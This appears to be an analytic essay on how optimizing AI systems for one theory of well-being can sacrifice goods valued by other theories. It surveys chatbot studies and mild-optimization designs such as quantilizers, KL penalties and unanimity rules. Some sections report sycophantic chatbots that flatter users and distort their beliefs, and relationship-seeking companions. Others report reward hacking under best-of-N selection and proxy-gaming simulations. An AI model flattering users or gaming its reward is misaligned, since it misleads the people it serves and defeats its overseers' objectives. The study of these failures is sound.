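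Most uses also seem unlikely to separate goods in this way. In Sharma's sample, the most common severe problem was potential distortion of a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Conversations about software made up about 40% of the total, and under 1% of them showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures don't cover every kind of separation, since a student who copies homework answers would not necessarily count.

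AI products seem to separate these goods only in certain designs and uses, but some of those are already common. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng's live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level that produced the most attachment. A third of the British participants in Kirk's study had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots.

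The longest of these trials lasted about a month, whereas friendships and skills develop over years. A small effect could fade as people get used to a product, or grow as they lose touch with friends. Researchers also told participants how often to use the chatbots, so the trials didn't measure how much time people would choose to take from other activities. Several of the trials used models that companies have since replaced.

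Self-reports have a different limit. People can report whether they feel understood, but a hedonist and a list theorist disagree about whether that feeling is what matters, and a survey that records only the feeling can't help the list theorist. Reports of satisfaction with friends don't measure friendship either. The mathematics test is the main exception. None of these studies measured pleasure, people's considered desires and objective goods equally well in the same participants.

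The table compares the products on all three. A dash means that the results described here give no clear evidence.

| Product | Pleasure | Fulfilled desires | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice | – | More problems solved | Less knowledge |
| Tutor that gives hints | – | More problems solved | Knowledge unchanged |
| Sycophantic adviser, one conversation | – | Higher ratings, but often not the impartial advice people thought they had | Less willingness to repair relationships |
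| Sycophantic adviser, three weeks | Better mood after conversations, less satisfaction with other people | Felt more understood by the chatbot | Time with others unchanged |
| Relationship-seeking companion | Early gain that shrank | Stronger desire for AI company, value disputed | Social health unchanged |
| Heavier use of ChatGPT (correlation only) | More loneliness | More dependence, value disputed | Less time with others |
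| Claude conversations with disempowerment potential | – | More approval, some later regret | False beliefs in a few cases |
| AI coding tools in early 2025 | – | Felt faster, but were slower | – |

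## Whether optimization leads to the options on which theories conflict

The chatbot trials compared a few versions of each product. A company that wanted people to enjoy its chatbot more could test thousands of versions and keep whichever scored highest. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for the option that scores highest on its objective. There is a simple argument that enough optimization pressure leads to the options on which theories of well-being conflict.

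At first, an optimizer can find changes that every theory counts as improvements, such as curing a painful disease without making anything else worse. It can make these changes whichever theory it optimizes for. Eventually they run out, and if the optimizer continues, it can make only disputed tradeoffs, which raise the score on one theory but not on another.

### Ten hours and four goods

We can test this argument on the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist from the earlier table. Suppose someone has ten free hours a week and first spends one hour each on health, relationships, knowledge and entertainment. All three theorists would welcome any use of the remaining six hours. How much they disagree about the best use depends on how quickly returns diminish.

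Suppose first that the value of a good grows with the logarithm of the hours spent on it, so each doubling of the hours adds the same amount. The hedonist's score is then

3 × ln(health) + 4 × ln(relationships) + 1 × ln(knowledge) + 2 × ln(entertainment)

The starting week scores 0 on every theory, because ln(1) = 0. Each theorist gets the highest score by dividing the hours in proportion to her weights. Each set of weights adds up to 10, so the weights are also the best numbers of hours. The table shows how much of the possible gain each theorist gets from each division.

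| Best division for | Hours on health, relationships, knowledge, entertainment | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 100% | 94% | 82% |
| Desire theorist | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| List theorist | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 86% | 94% | 100% |

The hedonist scores the list theorist's division at 8.8 out of a possible 10.2. She would rate 8.7 hours divided in her own way just as highly, so the disagreement is as bad for her as losing 1.3 hours. She still keeps everything she had at the start, because the list theorist only filled empty hours.

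Even on the frontier, where no time is empty, all three theorists agree on some improvements. If someone spends 2.5 hours on each good, they would all rather she spent 3 hours on health, 3 on relationships, 2 on knowledge and 2 on entertainment. Unanimous improvements run out only in a small region, where she spends exactly 3 hours on health, 3 to 4 on relationships, 1 to 3 on knowledge and 1 to 2 on entertainment.

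Now suppose that returns are constant, so the tenth hour spent on a good adds as much as the first. The starting week scores 10 on every theory. The hedonist would spend all ten hours on relationships, which scores 40 on hedonism. The list theorist gives health, relationships and knowledge equal weight, so she would score 30 on her own theory by spending all ten hours on any one of them. If she chooses knowledge, her week scores 10 on hedonism, the same as the starting week.

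The list theorist could have chosen relationships without lowering her own score, which would have given the hedonist everything she wanted. But if the list theorist's weight for knowledge were 3.1 instead of 3, knowledge would score 31 and relationships 30. An optimizer that uses only the list theorist's weights would then choose knowledge, giving up all of the hedonist's gain for one point.

The loss from the conflict therefore depends on the curvature of the returns. If value grew with the square root of the hours, the hedonist would get 76% of her possible gain at the list theorist's best division, a share between those in the two cases above. Curvature also affects whether extra resources make the conflict worse. With logarithmic returns, the hedonist's shortfall stays at about 1.4 points however many hours there are to divide, but with constant returns it grows from 30 points with ten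 hours to 300 with a hundred.

Returns probably diminish for most goods. Where they increase with practice, as in Hurka's argument for moderate specialisation, the weeks that different theorists consider best would differ more.

The argument also depends on an optimizer making the agreed improvements first, which it may have no reason to do. Suppose a planner who uses the list theorist's fixed weights has time for one reform. The first option would add 2 units of relationships, which she scores at +6 and the hedonist at +8. The second would add 4 units of knowledge and remove 3 of entertainment, which she scores at +9 and the hedonist at −2. She would choose the second, so the theories can conflict long before the agreed improvements run out.

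### When the tails come apart

The argument also has a statistical version, which applies to choices from a large set of options that two theories rank similarly but not identically. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the people with the most of one trait seldom have the most of another, even when the two traits are strongly correlated. Many more people are slightly below the top on the first trait than at it, so one of them probably has a better combination of the other factors that affect the second.

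In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) notes that grip strength and arm strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arm. He applies this idea to "happiness", which he thinks refers to several correlated things, including positive emotion and a sense of meaning. People who weigh these differently can agree about how happy most lives are and still disagree about which life is happiest.

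Suppose the options' scores on each of two theories follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. An optimizer picks the option that scores highest on the first theory.

| Number of options | Highest score on the second theory | Second theory's score for the option picked | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
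| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

These are averages over many such choices. The shortfall grows with the number of options, but so does the score on the second theory. Someone who accepts the second theory would do better by letting the optimizer pick from 1,000 options using the first theory (2.59) than by picking from ten herself (1.54).

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites Lewis's point that imperfect correlates of a goal are less correlated with it in the tails, and adds that heavily optimized systems end up in the tails. In this example, the correlation falls from 0.8 among all options to about 0.4 among the 1% that score highest on the first theory. People who compare only the best options will therefore see much more disagreement than there is among all options.

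The bell curves may understate the conflict, because in them the two theories are related in the same way everywhere. Alexander suspects that moral theories diverge more drastically, so that one theory's ideal world may be terrible according to another. The engineered descendants who feel bliss while doing nothing may be an example.

Scores with heavy tails can also remove the second theory's gains. A heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces an enormous value, while extreme values are very rare in a light-tailed one, such as a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this difference in language model training. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will approve of. The reward is a proxy for an answer's true value and equals that value plus an error.

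Kwa and colleagues study an optimizer that accepts only answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted answers rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with the true value, the average falls back to what it would be without any selection.

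The same reasoning applies to two theories if we replace the true value with what both count (the shared part) and the error with what only the first counts (the disputed part). Suppose the shared part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the disputed part exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². Among ten options, the largest disputed part is typically about 4, so the shared part still affects which option the first theory ranks highest. Among a million, the largest disputed part is typically over 1,000, while the shared part seldom exceeds 5. The top-ranked option is then almost always the one with the largest disputed part, and its shared part is no better than average.

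Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They warn that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. Nobody in this literature has measured the tails of disagreement between theories of well-being. These tails are probably light for ordinary lives, since a person can feel only so much pleasure in a day. A hedonist who thinks technology could produce vastly more pleasure than any present life contains should expect heavier tails.

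### Goods missing from the objective

Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all give some weight to each of the four goods. An objective that leaves out a good is much more dangerous, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force tradeoffs between them, and a robot optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum, because the robot can always use the resources to increase the attributes in its objective.

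This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm the robot uses.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four may reach 5, for a total of 20. If it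 continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1.

The same thing happens in the ten-hour example with logarithmic returns if an optimizer uses the list theorist's weights but leaves out relationships. It divides nearly all the time between the other three goods. The table shows the scores for different minimum amounts of time spent on relationships. The starting week scores 0, and the theorists' highest possible scores are 10.2, 9.4 and 9.9.

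| Time left for relationships | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 6 minutes | −2.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 36 seconds | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.7 |

In the last row, all three theorists prefer the starting week, with its six empty hours. When they disagreed only about weights, none of them got less than 82% of the possible gain. Diminishing returns limited the loss from that disagreement, but they increase the loss from omitting a good, because the last remaining minutes spent on a good are worth the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise find that returns that keep diminishing towards zero help satisfy their first condition.

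The list of goods that all the theories share is therefore more useful for designing an objective than for choosing between clinics and schools. A designer can use it to check that the objective includes every good on the list. Each good also needs enough weight to matter, because an extremely small weight has much the same effect as leaving the good out.

The distinction between disputed weights and omitted goods is less sharp when a theory values a good only as a means. Suppose a machine offered 20 units of pleasure an hour with no diminishing returns. The hedonist would then spend only half an hour in total on the four goods. A list theorist who saw no value in the machine would score that week at about −22. From her point of view, an objective that includes only pleasure omits health, relationships and knowledge, and it protected them only while they were the best way to get pleasure.

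*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the opposite mistake. In its main example, a system can stay at an instrumental goal or move on to a terminal goal worth a large reward, M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal, the system gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. A hedonist should therefore worry about an objective that gives even a small reward for knowledge in itself.

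### How language models rank values

Unlike the theorists in these examples, language models don't seem to give values fixed weights. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 36 kinds of conflict between ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. In one conflict, a country can dominate its region by building a water project that would devastate ecosystems downstream. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each answer expressed each value.

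Zhang and colleagues report full rankings for two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. Like the theorists' views, the rankings were broadly similar on what matters but differed on what matters more. Both had security, universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (care for people close to one) and self-direction in the top four, but GPT-5.2 ranked security first, while Qwen3-Max ranked it third, after universalism and benevolence. The two models ranked 7 of the 45 possible pairs of values in opposite orders.

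The rankings also changed with the situation. All ten models gave tradition and benevolence more priority in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire, and nine gave conformity less. When told to make an immediate and binding choice, all ten gave more priority to security and less to hedonism. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to follow one value as their supreme principle, that value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or hedonism.

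So a developer can't assume that a model that ranks values sensibly in a questionnaire will use the same ranking at work. But Schwartz's values include moral concerns as well as a person's own good, so these rankings are not theories of well-being. The models only answered questions about the conflicts and did not search for the option that best served a value, so the study doesn't show how far they would pursue that value.

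### Whether they can balance two goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave models a task much like the ten-hour example. At each of 100 steps, a model divided ten units between two goals with logarithmic returns. It saw a separate reward for each goal and a penalty if the totals drifted apart, so the best policy was to keep them nearly equal.

Both models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, tended to end up pursuing one goal and neglecting the other, often after a sensible start. In one run, Claude divided the units fairly evenly for several steps, then gave all ten to the first goal from the eleventh step onwards. The final totals were 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. Under the benchmark's formulas, the last step earned about 0.9 points for progress on the first goal and lost 460 for imbalance. Telling the models that they needed to balance the goals helped,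 but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may be partly responsible. If developers add up several rewards with fixed weights, the best policy is often to maximize one and ignore the rest, as the list theorist could do with constant returns. A model might then carry this habit over to tasks where returns diminish. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

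These results are weak evidence for the frontier argument. A strong optimizer would have balanced the goals, because balancing them scored highest, so the models failed by optimizing badly. The results do show that a system can reach a lopsided result without much optimization pressure. But both models are small and old, each had only ten runs per task, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples of failures without overall rates. Newer models may do much better.

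### How close real systems come to the frontier

One reply to the frontier argument is that real systems are too weak for it to matter. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) compares three language models with standard optimizers. The models tend to search greedily, improving on solutions they have already found. They do well when many good solutions are nearby, but they do worse than standard methods on physical tasks where the best solution is isolated.

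*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports similar results for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 on continuous mathematical problems. None matched mature algorithms, and they did worse as the number of variables grew. In 22 of 180 runs, the model stopped making progress. GPT-5-mini took about half an hour per run, while the standard algorithms took seconds. Models that have difficulty optimizing a few dozen variables seem unlikely to find the best possible way to arrange a human life.

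But these tests require the model to propose each solution itself. A model that can write and run code could use the standard algorithms instead. Companies also optimize a model's behaviour from outside when they train it on millions of ratings or choose between versions of a product. The weakness of a model's own search is therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour has been optimized.

A better reason to expect agreement is that many improvements remain that count as improvements on every theory. More than a billion people lack basic goods such as clean water, schooling or enough food, and an AI system that helped to provide these cheaply would do good by the standards of every mainstream theory. Better optimization could help people in areas like these for a long time before the theories' weights mattered much.

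That reason applies less well to how people spend their time. Someone whose evening is already full can't spend longer with a chatbot without giving something up, so even a modest optimizer that competes for her attention makes tradeoffs from the start. The ordinary chatbot that lowered students' test scores did so by making answers easier to get than knowledge, which didn't require searching for an extreme option.

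## Whether limited optimization stays where the theories agree

If searching hard leads an AI system to options on which the theories conflict, searching less hard might avoid them. Mild optimization means designing a system to stop short of the highest-scoring option. Most of these designs come from researchers worried about flawed objectives rather than theories of well-being. But the two problems overlap, because a list theorist sees hedonism as a flawed objective that leaves out part of what she values.

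### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold. In the ten-hour example with logarithmic returns, the list theorist's highest possible score is 9.9. A satisficer using her weights and a threshold of 8 could accept the hedonist's favourite week, which she scores at 8.1. It could also accept a week with only one hour for relationships, which she scores at 8.4 but the hedonist scores at 5.9 out of a possible 10.2. Raising the threshold to 9 would exclude both weeks. The threshold applies only to the list theorist's score, which is a poor guide to how much the hedonist would object.

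A satisficer may also pick the highest-scoring option. It may even build a maximizer, since doing so is an effective way to pass a threshold. A bounded objective weakens this incentive by capping the score, so going past the cap gains nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper on agents that accept shutdown, caps the task reward and ranks it below deference, honesty and low impact. But when it is uncertain whether the cap has been reached, a system can still raise its expected score by continuing to work.

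Thresholds are more useful when they apply to several objectives. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximizes one objective while keeping others above a minimum. With a minimum for harmlessness, its win-or-tie rate on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than that of the leading alternative. A designer could similarly maximize the hedonist's score while guaranteeing the list theorist 90% of her possible gain. This would protect her from a very bad result, but the system would trade the remaining 10% for more pleasure.

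### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the top tenth (or some other fraction), and picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability.

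Every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and every other action is excluded. If a person would do something harmful one time in 1,000, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 100. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times if it keeps only the top hundredth. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits expected harm in this way.

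The guarantee holds without anyone specifying the costs, so it covers a hedonist's costs and a list theorist's at once, but the system can still choose disputed options. Suppose someone with ten free evenings watches films on all ten in one week out of ten, and attends at least one lecture in the other weeks. With the fixed weights used earlier, the hedonist scores ten films highest. A quantilizer that used her weights and kept the top tenth would recommend ten films every week, just as a maximizer would. The full programme that the list theorist likes least would become exactly ten times as common.

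The guarantee also assumes that the objective leaves out only harms. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee fails if the objective can also leave out unlimited benefits, because these could offset very large harms in the average. Suppose the omitted part of the objective averages −1 in ordinary behaviour and never exceeds 2. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth could then lose up to 10 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 28 points on average. A list theorist thinks hedonism omits benefits as well as harms, since it gives no credit for knowledge in itself.

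Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the optimizers did. They did clearly better than simply imitating people only in the robot task, and only when they kept the top hundredth. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse.

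### Many decisions

Repeated decisions can break the guarantee. Suppose a system rewards time spent with a chatbot, and the tenth of weeks in which a user spends the most time with it are exactly the weeks in which she sees no friends. If her weeks are independent, she would see no friends for ten weeks in a row about once in ten billion ten-week periods. A quantilizer that chose each week separately from that top tenth would make this certain. If ten such weeks end a friendship, the expected harm from losing it rises ten-billion-fold.

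If each missed week instead did a fixed amount of harm, the total would rise only tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by assuming that harms are independent in this way. Friendships and skills don't fit that assumption well. A designer could instead quantilize over whole ten-week plans. The chance of ten weeks without friends would then be at most one in a billion, but the system would have much less freedom to improve each week.

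### Picking from several samples

Developers of language models often use a similar method called best-of-N, which generates N answers and picks the one with the highest reward. No answer becomes more than N times as likely, so best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger.

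One remedy is to choose at random among the answers, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidate actions, the better settings raised that rate by 8 or 9 percentage points. Most of the gain was lost when the odds were too even, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

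*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers another remedy, which is to penalize answers that are unlike the model's usual ones. This can exclude bizarre answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, but an unusual option is not necessarily one the theories disagree about. Every theory would welcome a cheap new treatment for a painful disease, although it would be unusual, while the list theorist objects to the ordinary choice of a film over a lecture.

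### Staying close to a reference policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When developers train a language model on a reward, they often penalize it for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under this penalty is

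new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior belief, with the reference policy as the prior.

Suppose the reference policy recommends a film 60% of the time and a lecture 40% of the time. The table shows how often a system would recommend a film if it used the hedonist's weights (2 for a film, 1 for a lecture) or the list theorist's (1 and 3).

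| Penalty | Hedonist's weights | List theorist's weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| β = 1 | 80% | 17% |
| β = 5 | 65% | 50% |
| No upper limit | 60% | 60% |

A strong penalty makes the two systems behave alike, but only because both copy the reference policy. The hedonist would still prefer more films, and the list theorist would still prefer more lectures.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the penalty more closely to agreement. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true objective in the situations the reference policy encounters. They then prove a lower limit on how much the true objective improves when a system pursues the proxy. If hedonism takes the place of the proxy and list theory that of the true objective, with gains measured in standard deviations, the limit is

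gain on list theory ≥ (gain on hedonism − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation between the two theories' scores under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system departs from the reference policy, and it penalizes rare choices more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, χ² is 1/q − 1, which is 9 for the top tenth. The table applies the formula and assumes that the hedonist's scores follow a bell curve.

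| Design | Gain on hedonism | Guaranteed gain on list theory, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed gain on list theory, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 | −1.07 |
| Quantilizer, top fifth | 1.40 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, strong | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The guarantee is cautious, and the list theorist would usually gain more than it guarantees. Still, the more closely two theories' scores correlate, the further the system can safely depart from the reference policy. Both correlations are plausible. If the medical students' ratings followed bell curves, their choices would correlate at about 0.6 with expected happiness and 0.8 with the ladder. But nobody has measured the correlation between hedonism and list theory.

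Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in simulations where the proxy was known to be flawed. The traffic proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the system blocked motorway on-ramps so that the other cars could go faster. The proxy for controlling a pandemic left out political consequences, and the one for treating diabetes gave more weight to low insulin costs than to health. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

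| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented harm in every case. It kept about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the pandemic. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real developer couldn't observe.

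A penalty also works less well if the reference policy is a learned imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that such an imitator assigns some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, which a strong optimizer can exploit. The paper recommends a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often pursuing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments. To prevent the fall, they propose a stopping rule that treats rewards as arrows and assumes the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy. The system stops as soon as going further would lower at least one reward within that angle.

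This prevented every fall in their experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a good estimate of the angle, because the system may stop too late if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer assumed.

In the ten-hour example with constant returns, the hedonist's and list theorist's weights are 26 degrees apart. Under the rule, a system that pursues the hedonist's score fills the six empty hours in proportion to her weights, then stops. The hedonist scores the resulting week at 28, and the desire theorist and the list theorist each score it at about 26. They would score ten hours of relationships higher, at 40, 30 and 30 respectively. The system stops too soon for all three because the rule protects every possible theory within 26 degrees, including theories that nobody holds.

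### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that aims for a target region instead of maximizing a score. The designer defines the region by choosing several measures and a set of acceptable totals for them. At each step, the system picks an action and a new target that keep the original target achievable on average. Many actions usually qualify, so the system can prefer those with fewer side effects or closer to a default policy. It never combines the measures into a single score, because the designer has already built the acceptable tradeoffs into the target.

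A designer could require at least 90% of the possible gain on each of the three theories' scores. With logarithmic returns, the desire theorist's favourite week meets this requirement, since it gives the hedonist 96% of the possible gain and the list theorist 95%. This target tracks agreement directly, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

A system can meet a target on average without meeting it in any particular case. With fixed weights, five films and five lectures score 15 for the hedonist and 20 for each of the others. A coin toss between ten films and ten lectures gives the same average scores, so a system with that target could toss the coin, and one theorist would strongly oppose the resulting programme whichever way it landed. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the totals less variable, which would favour five of each. They have so far tested the design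 only in small numerical experiments, so it is unclear how well it would work in a realistic setting.

### A unanimity rule

A designer could instead let a system search without limit but permit only changes that are improvements according to every theory. In the ten-hour example with logarithmic returns, this system stops once the week is a weighted average of the three theorists' favourite weeks, because no further change would be an improvement according to all three theories.

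Where the system stops depends on the person's starting week and on the order of changes. If someone already lives the hedonist's favourite week, the system changes nothing. Suppose someone else spends 3 hours on health, 3 on relationships, 2 on knowledge and 1 on entertainment, with one hour empty. All three theorists would approve of spending the empty hour on either knowledge or entertainment. Adding knowledge produces the list theorist's favourite week, while adding entertainment produces the desire theorist's, and the system stops in either case. The rule therefore needs another way to choose among permitted changes, such as asking the person.

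The table compares the rule with a quantilizer in the two statistical examples from earlier. In both, the system pursues one theory, and the table shows the second theory's score. In the light-tailed example, the two theories' scores have a correlation of 0.8. In the heavy-tailed one, the first theory occasionally gives an enormous score to something that has no weight in the second. We assume the status quo is an average option, with a score of 0 under the second theory.

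| | Best of a million options | Quantilizer, top tenth | Best of a million, with the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tails | 3.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Heavy tails | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With light tails, the quantilizer gives up most of the gain on the second theory for no benefit, while the unanimity rule gives up nothing because the best option is nearly always an improvement on both theories. With heavy tails, both designs help a little, but only the unanimity rule ensures that the outcome is never worse according to the second theory.

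That assurance depends on accurate scores. A real system would have to estimate what each theory implies, and an intensive search could find options that wrongly score as acceptable on every estimate. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a reward model has to be reliable on the cases that optimization leads to, not just on typical examples. A designer might therefore want both a unanimity rule to deal with disagreement between theories and a penalty for unusual choices to deal with errors in the estimates.

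### Ordinary behaviour as the reference

Quantilizers and reference-policy penalties need a distribution that people trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Theories of well-being add a further difficulty because theorists disagree about which options are bad.

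Ordinary behaviour often involves disputed tradeoffs. Many of the Cornell students, for example, would have chosen higher pay over extra sleep, even though they expected the sleep to make them happier. A system that imitated those choices would start from a tradeoff that many hedonists reject. The unanimity rule has a similar bias, because it leaves disputed features of the status quo in place.

A defender can reply that these are people's own tradeoffs, and that leaving them alone is different from imposing them. This reply is good when the reference is the user's own considered behaviour, but weaker when the reference averages over millions of people, since a scholar would then get advice based partly on what footballers do. It also doesn't justify a quantilizer that makes some of those choices ten times as common. Designers could base the reference on choices people make with time and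 good advice, like those of the medical students, but a hedonist would still dispute many of them.

### The cost of restraint

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would significantly reduce performance, and says the approach is unlikely to be cost-effective. The loss would be greatest where the theories agree. For example, someone who wants a cure for a painful disease has no reason to prefer a system limited to the top tenth of what researchers already do.

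One reply is to restrain a system only where restraint matters. MIRI describes a version of the quantilizer that limits its impact in a chosen domain and leaves it freer elsewhere. A designer could let a system search hard for medical treatments but restrict how it competes for people's time in the evening. Restraint may also sacrifice little where returns diminish. For example, the other two theorists rate the desire theorist's favourite week nearly as highly as their own favourites.

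Competition is harder to deal with. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering might lose users to one that didn't. This disadvantage could shrink, since people in Kirk's trial came to find colder chatbots more engaging over the month. A rule that bound every company would remove the disadvantage, but regulators would then need a way to tell disputed tradeoffs from improvements that every theory accepts.
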